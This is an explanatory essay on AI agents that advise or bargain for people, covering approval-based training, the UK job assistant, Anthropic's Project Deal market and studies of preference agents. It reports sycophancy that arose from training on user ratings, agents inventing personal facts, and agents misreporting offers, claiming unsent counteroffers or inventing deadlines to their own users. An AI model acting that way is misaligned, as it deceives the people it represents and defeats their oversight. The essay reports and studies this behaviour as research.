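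Participants of all races generally preferred an official who was a Black woman with five or six years of training. Black participants preferred a Black official to AI, but when none was available they had no clear preference between AI and officials of other races. People expected AI to be more efficient than officials but less able to allow for people's different circumstances.

Like the symbolic effects of a mixed police unit, these answers are about expectations, and nobody's application was at stake. But they are a reason not to assume that people will see a human caseworker as warm and a machine as cold. Someone who expects an official to treat her unfairly has less to gain from dealing with a human, and she may reasonably care more about how the decision is made than about who or what makes it.

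### How training on approval can reward warmth

Developers usually train a conversational model partly on people's judgements of its replies. A simplified version of the process has four steps:

1. A person asks for something and the model replies.
2. The person, or a paid rater, scores the reply or picks the better of two.
3. The developer trains a second model to predict those scores.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that its replies get higher predicted scores.

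The timing of the second step matters. A job seeker usually gives her thumbs up at the end of the conversation, weeks before she knows whether it led to a job she wanted. Let w be the warmth of the reply, e the result she expects and o the result she eventually gets. Her score at the end of the conversation is roughly

r = αw + βe

where α and β are the weights she puts on warmth and on results. The actual result, o, does not appear. Training can raise r by making replies kinder or by making her more hopeful, and neither need bring her closer to the job.

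Suppose Priya wants work that finishes by three o'clock so that she can collect her daughter. In one reply, the AI sympathises with how hard it is to juggle work and children and promises to bear her hours in mind, but doesn't change her job search. In another, it asks which days she can work and how far she can travel, limits the search to jobs that fit, and warns her that there are only four. She would rate the first reply 6.5 out of 7 on the day, but 3 a month later, after seeing only evening shifts. She would rate the second 5.5 on the day and 6 a month later.

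If a share q of all ratings arrive after the month is up, the average scores are

first reply: 6.5(1 − q) + 3q = 6.5 − 3.5q

second reply: 5.5(1 − q) + 6q = 5.5 + 0.5q

The second reply gets the higher average only if q is above 0.25. With these invented numbers, a developer that collects fewer than a quarter of its ratings late would train the model to give the reply that leaves Priya with evening shifts.

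Something similar happened in practice in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Trials with users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

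The users in those trials weren't unusually gullible. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic replies about a personal conflict left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers have since replaced those models, and later ones may flatter less, but user approval alone would not correct the problem, because participants rated the sycophantic replies more highly.

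It helps to collect ratings after people have seen how the advice turned out, if a developer can. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained models to give advice in settings such as shopping and choosing a course. Ordinary training on raters' approval taught the models to make raters optimistic. Models gave advice that served people better when they were trained on scores that raters gave after seeing a simulated outcome.

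For an employment service, even a late rating is a poor measure of influence. Priya's satisfaction will depend more on whether her town has school-hours jobs than on how good the assistant is. People also rate a listener lower after a refusal, so an assistant would get a lower late score for telling her accurately that nothing suitable is open.

Warmth can be useful too. If a kind reply encourages Priya to mention her daughter, the assistant can act on a preference that a colder form would not have revealed. A developer could reward both warmth and acting on her preferences by scoring a reply partly on whether the search changed as she asked, which software can check without waiting for her opinion.

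### Britain's job assistant

In January 2026, Britain's technology ministry chose Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The first planned users are job seekers. FutureScot reports in *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* that using it will be optional.

The assistant is mainly meant to advise people, direct them to the right service for their circumstances, and keep information between visits so that they don't have to start again each time. The advice is meant to include personalised career guidance, explanations of what support exists and help with getting training. Users will control what information the assistant keeps and can opt out.

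An assistant with memory could keep people's wishes from getting lost when their caseworker changes. If it remembered Priya's three o'clock limit from month to month, it would record preferences better than many offices do. But the record would still have to reach the person or system that selects the jobs and courses.

Anthropic's announcement gives the assistant no power to award a benefit, cut one or decide who gets a place on a course, but it doesn't expressly forbid these things or list decisions reserved for officials. Routing people to a service also affects what help they get, even though it isn't a formal decision. If the assistant sends Priya to a job board when she would have qualified for a funded course, nobody has refused her the course, so she has no refusal to appeal and may never learn that the course existed.

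When the project began, the ministry expected a pilot later in 2026, according to MLex's *Anthropic to create AI assistant to help UK jobseekers* (2026). Anthropic said the government would test the assistant before any wider release, but gave no start date or measure of success. It is unclear whether the pilot has kept to that timetable.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs jobcentres and pays Universal Credit, is building its own online jobs and careers service. *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026), a government post, promises "intelligent matching to jobs that fit your skills and schedule" and mentions a single parent looking for work that fits school hours. This promise to give some weight to a person's preferences goes further than anything in Anthropic's announcement. The post also promises to "measure what matters" and stop what doesn't work, but it doesn't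 name the measures.

If the government measures user satisfaction, it will mostly learn whether users felt cared for. It would learn something more important by counting the people who find work, but Priya would count as a success even if she took an evening job and paid a neighbour to collect her daughter. Neither measure would show whether the service had kept its promise about schedules.

The DWP's service will also let the department see what Universal Credit claimants have done and whether they are meeting the commitments they agreed with their work coach, the caseworker at the jobcentre. A claimant who knows this may hesitate to type that she would rather not work nights. If she leaves this out, the service can't take it into account when matching her to jobs.

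### A model that selects claims for review

The DWP is also testing an AI model that helps select Universal Credit claims for checking, IBTimes UK reported on 19 November in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. Critics worry about bias, secrecy and stress for claimants.

The checks are called Targeted Case Reviews. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the DWP carries them out when it thinks a claim is at risk of being incorrect, which can mean that the person is getting too much or too little, or that there may be fraud. The model and the GOV.UK assistant are separate projects.

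| | GOV.UK job assistant | Claim-review model |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact | The job seeker, if she wants to | The department |
| What the software does | Advises, remembers and routes | Helps select claims for checking |
| What the person can choose | Whether to use it and what it remembers | Nothing about the selection |
| Should her preferences matter? | Yes, when it suggests jobs or training | No, only the facts of her claim |

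In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and how the results differed between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It included none of the breakdowns he requested. The reply is consistent with the test reported in the news four weeks later, because a review is not a fraud investigation and a member of staff comes in between. But a review can lead to an investigation, and the distinction might not reassure a claimant when that happens.

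How much the model matters depends on more than whether staff make the final decision. Austria's highest administrative court recognised this when it asked how much weight advisers would give a score. Here the model affects claimants before an official opens the file. Staff can't find a mistake in a claim that nobody selects, and people whose claims are selected have to answer questions that others don't. To judge the model, an outsider would need to know what share of the selected claims turned out to be wrong, how that compares with the share in a random sample, and whether both figures vary between groups.

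A claimant could meet both systems in the same week. She might have a pleasant conversation with the assistant about retraining and then get a letter demanding bank statements. Her opinion of the conversation would be accurate, but it would not be evidence of how the department had chosen her claim.

### Testing whether a job preference changes the options

The assistant is a good candidate for a preference-change test because a tester can give it invented job seekers. The tester would write two profiles of someone like Priya, with the same skills, location and work history, that differ only in whether she wants work that ends by three or is happy with any hours. The tester would then compare the jobs, courses and services the assistant offers for each profile.

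A simple measure of the difference between two lists, A and B, is the share of all the items on them that appear on only one:

d(A, B) = 1 − (number of items on both lists) / (number of items on either list)

Suppose each version gets ten suggestions, with four in common. There are then 16 different suggestions, and d = 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Some of that difference may arise because language models vary from one run to the next. If two runs of the same version have eight suggestions in common out of 12, then d = 0.33 with no change of preference. Only the excess, about 0.42, could be the effect of asking for different hours. A tester would need many profiles and many runs to be confident of it.

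The tester must also check that the suggestions changed in the right direction. For Priya, the tester could count how many of the suggested jobs finish by three. If seven out of ten do when Priya asks for school hours and two out of ten do when she doesn't, the assistant is using her preference as she meant it.

Invented profiles can't show what happens after the conversation, so the government would also need records from real users who agree to share them. These should include each person's stated preference, the suitable vacancies open that day, the options she saw and their order, what she applied for and what she got. For Universal Credit claimants, they should also include what the work coach went on to require. If the assistant shows Priya only school-hours jobs but her coach expects her to apply for evening shifts as well, her preference has changed which jobs she sees without freeing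 her from having to seek evening work.

To test whether stated preferences influence which jobs appear, the assistant could ask a randomly chosen half of its users about their hours before showing any jobs, and ask the other half afterwards. If preferences have influence, the first half's opening list should include more jobs that fit their hours, and the second half should see just as many once they have answered. This would be fairer than comparing users who want different hours, which would be misleading because people who want school hours differ in other ways from people who don't.

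The same trial could measure tracking. The government would run several versions of the assistant, some chattier than others. Before seeing any jobs, users would rate how well the assistant had understood them. The government could then check whether a change of preference changed the jobs on offer most in the versions that users rated as most understanding.

Scarcity would complicate the results, as it does with housing. If no employer within reach offers work that ends by three, an assistant that took Priya's request seriously may still give both versions of her nearly identical lists. A tester could identify these cases from the records of open vacancies, then check whether the assistant had told Priya that nothing fitted or had simply shown her the evening shifts.

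## A market in which Claude agents bargained for 69 people

A job assistant like the British one suggests vacancies, but the job seeker still decides which to apply for. A preference agent is an AI system that uses a description of someone's preferences or past choices to decide or bargain for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when the company's Claude models bought and sold second-hand goods for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Some people had a weaker agent than others, and nobody told them. The company recorded both what people got and what they thought of it, so the two can be compared, which was not possible in the ride-hailing studies.

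### Four copies of one market

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's standing instructions. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which the company paid afterwards as a gift card, plus their earnings from sales and minus what they had spent.

The agents traded on Slack, the office messaging system. They took turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, no human could step in, and agents did not consult their owners during bidding wars or to approve a price. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way in the real world.

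Four markets ran at the same time, with the same people, goods and interviews.

| Market | Agents | Visible to staff | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Random mix of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No |
| C | Random mix of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | No | No |
| D | All Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was the company's leading model at the time and Haiku 4.5 its smallest. The company has since released much stronger models. In each mixed market, each person had a 50% chance of getting Opus and otherwise got Haiku. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups' results are good evidence of the model's effect.

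Staff saw their results from all four markets and answered a survey without knowing which market was real or how the four differed. They then learned that market A was the real one and met to hand over the goods.

### What the stronger model was worth

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Each deal involved two people, so the average person took part in about 5.4 deals.

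| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and the result for each item's chance of selling narrowly misses that threshold.

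Relative to the mean price of $20.05, Opus got sellers about 13% more than Haiku did and saved buyers about 12%. The extra $2.68 for sellers is 22% of the median price of $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison because the $2.68 is also an average over all the goods, including expensive ones. Someone who made 5.4 deals would have lost roughly $14 by having Haiku instead of Opus, not counting the deals that Haiku never made.

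Some differences were much larger. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and Haiku sold the same ruby for $35. Opus asked for $60 and several interested agents bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Both agents worked from the same interview with the owner but used it differently. Nothing had gone wrong when the owner stated a preference or when Claude recorded it.

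Items sold for an average of $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. These averages cover different goods, which may explain some of the gap. Anthropic also warns that its price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Whether Opus gained by bargaining or by finding opportunities matters for judging how well it bargains, but much less to the owner, who benefits either way.

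### Did people notice?

In the survey, people rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic concluded that people represented by Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The Decoder put this more strongly in *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, adding "and the losers don't even notice" in the headline and writing in the article that they "had no idea they were losing out."

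The fairness ratings are weak support for this. Both ends of the scale mean "unfair", so opposite complaints can cancel out. If the two ends stand for the buyer and the seller, someone whose Haiku agent sold too cheaply might answer 2 and someone whose Haiku agent paid too much might answer 6, giving an average of 4, the rating for a fair deal. Scoring the ratings by whether each person thought their own side had lost would be more informative. Even then, a deal can be fair when an agent has represented its user poorly. A buyer and a seller may both be content with $35 for a ruby, though a better agent would have got the seller $65.

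People were slightly more satisfied with deals made by Opus, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.378), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.7. The true difference could be zero, or as large as the difference between AI and human replies in Yin and colleagues' experiment on feeling heard.

The most direct evidence comes from people's rankings of their bundles of purchases and sales from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher. If they had all been guessing, a split at least that uneven would have occurred 34.5% of the time, so the result does not show that people could tell the difference.

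It doesn't show that they couldn't, either. Let q be the chance that a person ranks the Opus bundle higher. The probability of a 17–11 split is proportional to

L(q) = q¹⁷ × (1 − q)¹¹

and dividing L(q) by L(0.5) shows how well each value of q explains the split compared with pure guessing. If a share s of people can always tell and the rest guess, then q = (1 + s)/2.

| Share who can tell (s) | q | Probability of a 17–11 split, relative to guessing |
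|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.0004 |

If a fifth of people can tell, the split is nearly twice as likely as it is if nobody can. Someone who had thought those two possibilities equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 66%. The figures are strong evidence only against the idea that most people could tell.

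With 28 people, the experiment also had little chance of detecting modest awareness. At least 20 of them would have had to rank Opus higher for the result to be statistically significant. If a fifth of people could tell the difference, they would reach that number only about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this level of awareness, the company would have needed about 190 people who had used both models.

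The 11 people who preferred their Haiku bundle may also have been right, since Opus did better on average but not necessarily for everyone. Haiku might have found one person the only lamp they wanted. If Opus gave the better bundle to 65% of people, about 18 of 28 perfect judges would rank it first, one more than the 17 who did.

A better test would compare each person's ranking with their own results instead of with the name of the model. The interviews covered what people wanted for their goods and what they would pay for others', so a researcher could estimate each person's gain in each market as

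G = Σ(price received − lowest acceptable price) + Σ(most they would pay − price paid)

with the first sum covering items sold and the second covering items bought. It is the same idea as a driver's gain over her reservation wage. If people tended to rank their markets in order of G, they were noticing how well they had done, even if they had no idea that the models differed.

Survey participants saw all four results side by side, so the ruby's owner could compare $65 with $35. An ordinary customer with a single agent would see only the $35. Even disabled people in Arkansas, who could not see the algorithm, could compare their care hours with the previous year's. If Anthropic's staff found the difference hard to spot with four results in front of them, a customer with one would probably find it harder. This lack of a comparison is a better reason to worry about unnoticed losses than the 17–11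 split.

### A cowboy and a hard bargain

The agents were good at following requests about style. An employee called Rowan asked for a really dramatic agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and it kept up this style in its listings and its haggling. When another agent offered a folding bike for around $75, Rowan's agent described walking dusty trails until its boots had holes in them, proposed $55 and settled on $65.

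In another market, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike, apparently the same one, to the same buyer for $38. Rowan's instructions were the same in both markets, so they can't explain the $27 difference, but the seller had a weaker agent the second time. Rowan could easily check that the agent was speaking like a cowboy, but neither person could see why the price had changed.

Other people asked for a bargaining strategy. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Claude later read the interview transcripts to identify everyone who had asked for aggressive bargaining, and Anthropic compared their results with other people's. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to about $1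 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which was not significant either.

Asking prices therefore seem to have affected results, unlike instructions to negotiate hard. Perhaps a specific price gives an agent a target, while "negotiate hard" mostly changes its tone. Some of the $6 could also reflect the quality of the goods, since people ask more for better things. Two agents could also start from different prices after the same interview, as happened with the ruby.

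The experiment gives good evidence that the model mattered, but its evidence that instructions did not matter is much weaker. People chose their own instructions, so this was not a preference-change test, and those who asked for a tough agent may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results. The estimated effect of tough instructions on what buyers paid is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. Telling an agent to bargain hard could therefore have saved a buyer more than the $2.45 saving that came with Opus.

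In Anthropic's more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Because the researchers changed the instructions themselves, this is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison between people who had asked for tough agents and people who had asked for gentle ones.

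*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests why instructions may do so little. It reports that agents formed early beliefs about what the other side wanted and acted on them, but did not reliably benefit from doing so. Making them fill in a template of what they would give and ask for before each offer did not help. They could describe a sensible trade but had trouble building on it over several rounds.

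Other evidence suggests that an agent's manner can matter. In a negotiation competition run by MIT, warmer agents got better results against other AI agents, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension between its results and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. Instructions may therefore change prices in some cases, but an agent that sounds tough isn't necessarily getting its user a better one.

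Not everyone was aiming for the best price. An employee called Mark said that because he would be trading with coworkers, "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". If his agent was pleasant and his colleagues thought well of him, he got a result he cared about, and he might have been happy to lose a few dollars for it. The survey had no question about what colleagues thought of each other's agents. For someone like Mark, much of representing his preferences faithfully is following the style he asked for.

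### A second snowboard

One participant came to collect his purchases and found that Claude had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was amused that the agent had happened to model his taste so accurately, but people rarely want two of the same snowboard. In the terms of the preference-change test, the agent was right about his preference (p) but didn't know that he already owned the snowboard, which belongs in everything else about him (x). A friend sent to buy him a snowboard would probably have asked whether he had one.

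Agents also made up missing details. One employee offered colleagues a free day with her dog, and an agent discussing the arrangement explained a delay by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. The two agents agreed on a date, and the visit took place as planned. The invented move did no harm, but an agent that made up a fact about someone's health or income while dealing with a benefits office could cause serious trouble.

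Anthropic's *Project Swap* found that the agents traded well but the market fell short, mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Participants ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat an agent put a pair of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Volunteers and their employer

Everyone in *Project Deal* was a volunteer who worked for the company that made the agents. They may be unusually forgiving of Claude, or unusually quick to spot its mistakes. They were trading unwanted belongings with colleagues and spending money from their employer, so they had little reason to resent a bad price. Someone whose weak agent lost them $14 on a flat deposit might look at the deal more carefully.

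People may also have been satisfied for reasons other than price. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, who analyse the economics of AI agents, describe users as weighing the quality of a decision against the effort they save. An employee who sold a broken bike without writing an advert may have been pleased with either $38 or $65. In the survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, but this doesn't show they thought their agent had bargained well.

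The company was studying its own product and has an interest in the market. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), the company has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it uses its own agents for this kind of bargaining. A finding that the larger model gets better prices could encourage customers to pay for it. But the claim that customers can't tell the difference is a poor advertisement for an expensive model, and the company also published its statistically insignificant results.

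### Unequal agents in other tests

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that people with weaker agents are at a disadvantage. It set stronger and weaker models against each other as buyers and sellers in simulated consumer markets, and the side with the weaker agent lost money. The amounts were small, but could add up to a systematic disadvantage if many people relied on such agents. Anthropic describes its findings from *Project Deal* as similar. The main addition in *Project Deal* was the use of real people and goods they wanted to trade.

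An agent can also cost its owner money simply because others know it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.725 a round in mixed groups, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human. Other players made lower opening offers to those labelled as AI, left them out of more agreements and gave them less when they were included. The gap appeared even when the label described the AI as acting on a person's behalf. *Project Deal* could not detect this effect because every trader was an AI.

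Keeping the owner involved might help. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games, in which both sides used the same model. In some runs, an agent had only a written description of its user's preferences, much as in *Project Deal*. In others, another language model played the user, and the agent could ask it questions and needed its consent to a deal.

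A side's payout was 13.7% higher on average when a user was involved, even though agents without a user had been given all the relevant preferences in writing. A conversation at the start accounted for about half of the gain. A user who only gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you" brought no improvement, so the benefit came from what users contributed. The gain varied by game and model. Two games in which each side had to discover which items the other valued showed no clear gain, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, too little to distinguish from zero.

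But agents could also mislead users who stayed involved. In 14.3% of the games, Pan and colleagues found agents misbehaving towards their own users. For example, an agent might report that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48, claim to have sent a counteroffer it had never sent, or invent a deadline to hurry the user into agreeing. This behaviour was unrelated to the payout, so a good price did not show that the agent had been honest. Users could not have caught it, because they saw only their private conversation with the agent, not what it had said to the other side.

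## Whether people can judge how well an agent knows their preferences

A user cannot tell when an agent misreports an offer she never sees, but she might notice when it gets her preferences wrong. Two studies from 2026 each tested this by asking people how well their agents represented them and comparing the agents' answers with the people's own.

### Helping to build an agent

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that could answer questions about home energy as those people would. Each person filled in a survey about their values, personality, household and home. OpenAI's GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description, which the person then corrected in an interview of about an hour.

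People mostly added information. One explained that she would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows", and another wanted the agent to know about a health condition that made it risky to turn the heating down. They also toned down some compliments, such as a line calling one man environmentally responsible.

They then tested the agent on two or three invented questions, such as whether suppliers should be free to offer a cheap tariff that cuts off power to cookers and kettles on winter evenings. The person answered first, then read the agent's answer. If the two answers differed a lot, GPT-5 revised the description and the agent tried again if there was time.

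In a later survey, the 12 people answered questions about five new scenarios, and their agents answered the same questions separately. Ten people strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. None of them had seen how their agent answered the new questions.

The agents' actual performance varied much more than these ratings. Some agents took the same side as their owner on every new question, while at least one took the opposite side nearly every time. Because 10 of the 12 people chose the top rating, the ratings could barely distinguish the good agents from the bad ones.

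The agents' answers also differed from their owners' in consistent ways. People sometimes neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but agents never gave that answer, and they were more likely to answer "strongly". The agents' answers were also more alike. When a school with spare solar power asked neighbours to accept a smaller discount so that it could fund summer activities, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale.

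The most striking difference was over a proposal to charge all electric cars 25% more slowly when renewable power was likely to be scarce for a week or more. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the owner opposed it. Owners worried about needing the car in a hurry, while agents wrote about managing the grid. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had no relevant details and tended to appeal to their "core values".

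Agents matched their owners best on questions that most people answered the same way, and an agent could get those right while knowing little about its owner. An owner could not see this pattern because she saw only her own agent, and one wrong answer looks like a one-off mistake. But a government that consulted thousands of such agents about slowing down car charging could find much more support for the idea than their owners would have expressed.

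### Why a poor agent can seem accurate

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. One is that the tests tended to end in success. If an agent answered badly in the interview, its description could be revised, so most people left having seen good answers. They couldn't tell how the agent would do on other subjects.

The corrections could also be too specific. Agents kept supporting a social tariff (a discount for people on certain benefits) until their descriptions said their owners preferred other kinds of help. One agent with this correction then opposed a new proposal involving a social tariff, but its owner was neutral.

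Vague descriptions can also seem personal. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, and it helps explain why people find psychic readings accurate. A statement such as "you care about fairness but like to make your own decisions" would suit most people. Helping to build the agent may strengthen this effect because people see their own details going into it. They may also become attached to the agent because they helped make it, which psychologists call the IKEA effect.

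Finally, people may like an agent that makes them look good. One participant wanted the social tariff to be cheaper at certain times of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent instead pointed out that some households would struggle to change when they used power. The participant decided that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent won this approval by taking a kinder position than the participant's, rather than by agreeing as sycophantic models do.

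Fell did not test these causes separately. A study could do so by giving some people the agent they had helped to build and others an agent built from a stranger's answers. If people rated a stranger's agent nearly as highly, the Barnum effect would be a good explanation.

Fell also warns against treating the later survey as a true record of what people wanted. Most people don't have settled views on energy tariffs and may answer the same question differently a few weeks later, so a mismatch could mean that the agent was wrong or that its owner had changed her mind. But random changes of mind would not all go the same way, so the one-sided disagreement over car charging is better evidence of a fault in the agents than any single mismatch.

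Owners also shifted their views towards their agents' answers, which explains some of the agreement at the end of the interviews. One man who had opposed automatic control of his appliances read his agent's answer and realised that his objection was to other people controlling them. He may have come to understand his own view better, or the agent may have persuaded him to adopt a new one.

### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

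A study of 12 people cannot show how common this is. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran an experiment with 267 people on a simpler kind of preference, choosing between lotteries. They compared telling an agent what someone wants with showing it the person's choices. Economists call what people say they want stated preferences, and what their choices imply revealed preferences.

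Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while they wrote. They then made 13 new choices. One agent received only the person's earlier choices and another received only the prompt, and both predicted the new choices. The agents' decisions could determine a person's bonus, so people had a reason to write a careful prompt.

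The match rate is the share of a person's own choices that their agent predicts correctly:

M = (new choices predicted correctly) / 13

| What the agent received | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is less than half a question out of 13. The first row matters more for judging how well an agent knows someone. An agent with no information about a person still got 65% right, because people often choose alike. Of the 35 points left to gain, the prompts added six, about a sixth, and the choices added nine, about a quarter. Most of the success of an agent that is right 71% of the time therefore comes from predicting what people in general would choose, though the score may suggest that it knows its owner well.

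An agent did as well with just two of a person's choices as it did with the prompt, provided the choices came from difficult questions or from questions designed to reveal departures from standard theory. Two choices from easy questions were not enough. In one easy question, the first lottery paid $4 or $2 and the second paid $3 or $1, and the first was also more likely to pay its higher prize. Almost anyone would choose the first, so the choice reveals very little about the person.

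### A preference that is hard to put into words

Two of the lottery questions show why writing a good prompt is difficult:

1. $3 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4
2. A 25% chance of $3, or a 20% chance of $4

The chances in question 2 are those in question 1 divided by four. Let u(3) and u(4) be how much a person values each prize, with nothing worth 0. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of such choices, she should choose the $3 in question 1 if

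u(3) > 0.8 × u(4)

and in question 2 if

0.25 × u(3) > 0.2 × u(4)

Multiplying both sides of the second line by four gives the first, so she should choose the same prize both times. But many people choose the certain $3 in question 1 and the 20% chance of $4 in question 2.

Suppose Hana chooses this way and has to explain her choices to an agent. If she writes "play it safe", the agent will take the 25% chance of $3 and get question 2 wrong. If she writes "go for the highest average payout", it will get question 1 wrong, because it will choose the $4 gamble both times. That gamble has the higher average payout in both questions ($3.20 versus $3.00, and $0.80 versus $0.75).

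A better prompt would tell the agent to take a guaranteed amount unless the gamble pays much more, but to choose the bigger prize when both options are unlikely to pay. To write it, Hana would first have to notice this pattern in her own choices. Even this prompt would not cover one of the new questions, which offered a 95% chance of $3 or a 91% chance of $4, because both options are likely but not certain to pay.

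In an April draft of the paper, based on 147 people, 76% departed from the standard theory in this or a similar way at least once. For the other 24%, a prompt worked about as well as a list of choices, so people with simple, consistent preferences seem to lose little by describing them in words.

The 73% match rate for AI-written prompts suggests that words can convey most of what people's choices reveal, but that people have trouble finding the right words. The result depends on the model, though, because when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its prompts were no better than people's own.

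### Picking the better agent

Participants also chose which agent would act for them, the one given their choices or the one given their prompt. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that later did better, which is not clearly different from guessing (p = 0.133).

The agent given a person's choices did better than the agent given their prompt for 46% of people. The rest were split almost evenly between ties and people whose prompt did better. Always handing over the choices would therefore have picked the better agent more than 60% of the time when the two didn't tie. People did slightly worse than that, even though they could draw on what they knew about themselves.

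But 13 questions are too few to show reliably which agent is better for a given person. In the April draft, the two agents gave the same answer to 75% of the questions, so only about three questions decided which one came out ahead. If the agent that is really better for someone is right in 60% of the disagreements, the chance that it wins at least two out of three is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

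Someone who knew which agent was better would then pick the winner only 65% of the time, so 56% is a less poor result than it first appears. It is still evidence against the idea that most people could tell, and stronger evidence than *Project Deal* provided, because it comes from nearly 200 people instead of 28.

In the draft, most people (85%) chose an agent they believed was at least as good as the other, so their decisions made sense given their beliefs, but those beliefs were often mistaken. People who chose the agent based on their written prompt expected it to do 7.3 percentage points better than the one based on their choices, but it did 4.1 points worse. When explaining their decision, 77% mentioned the AI's abilities and only 50% mentioned their own ability to communicate, although the main weakness was in what they had written.

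### When words and choices conflict

In the April draft, giving agents both the prompt and the person's earlier choices worked no better than giving them the choices alone. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 72% of people's choices with both and 75% with only the earlier choices. When the two pointed to different answers, it followed the prompt 66% of the time, although the earlier choices were the better guide. GPT-5.4 gave the earlier choices more weight and did about as well with both as with the choices alone.

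An agent has good reasons to put a person's words ahead of her past choices. She might write "take fewer risks" because she regrets the risks she took before, and an agent that copied those choices would repeat the behaviour she wants to change.

Choices can also reflect what was available instead of what a person wanted. If a homeless woman accepts a flat far from her sister for fear of getting nothing, an agent that learned from her record might infer that she doesn't mind the distance. Everyone in the lottery experiment was free to choose either option, so its results give a housing office no reason to stop asking people what they want.

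### Adviser, coach or delegate

People who can't tell how well an agent knows them have good reason to check its decisions. Fell's participants all at first wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with their permission. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured what people can lose by keeping this kind of control.

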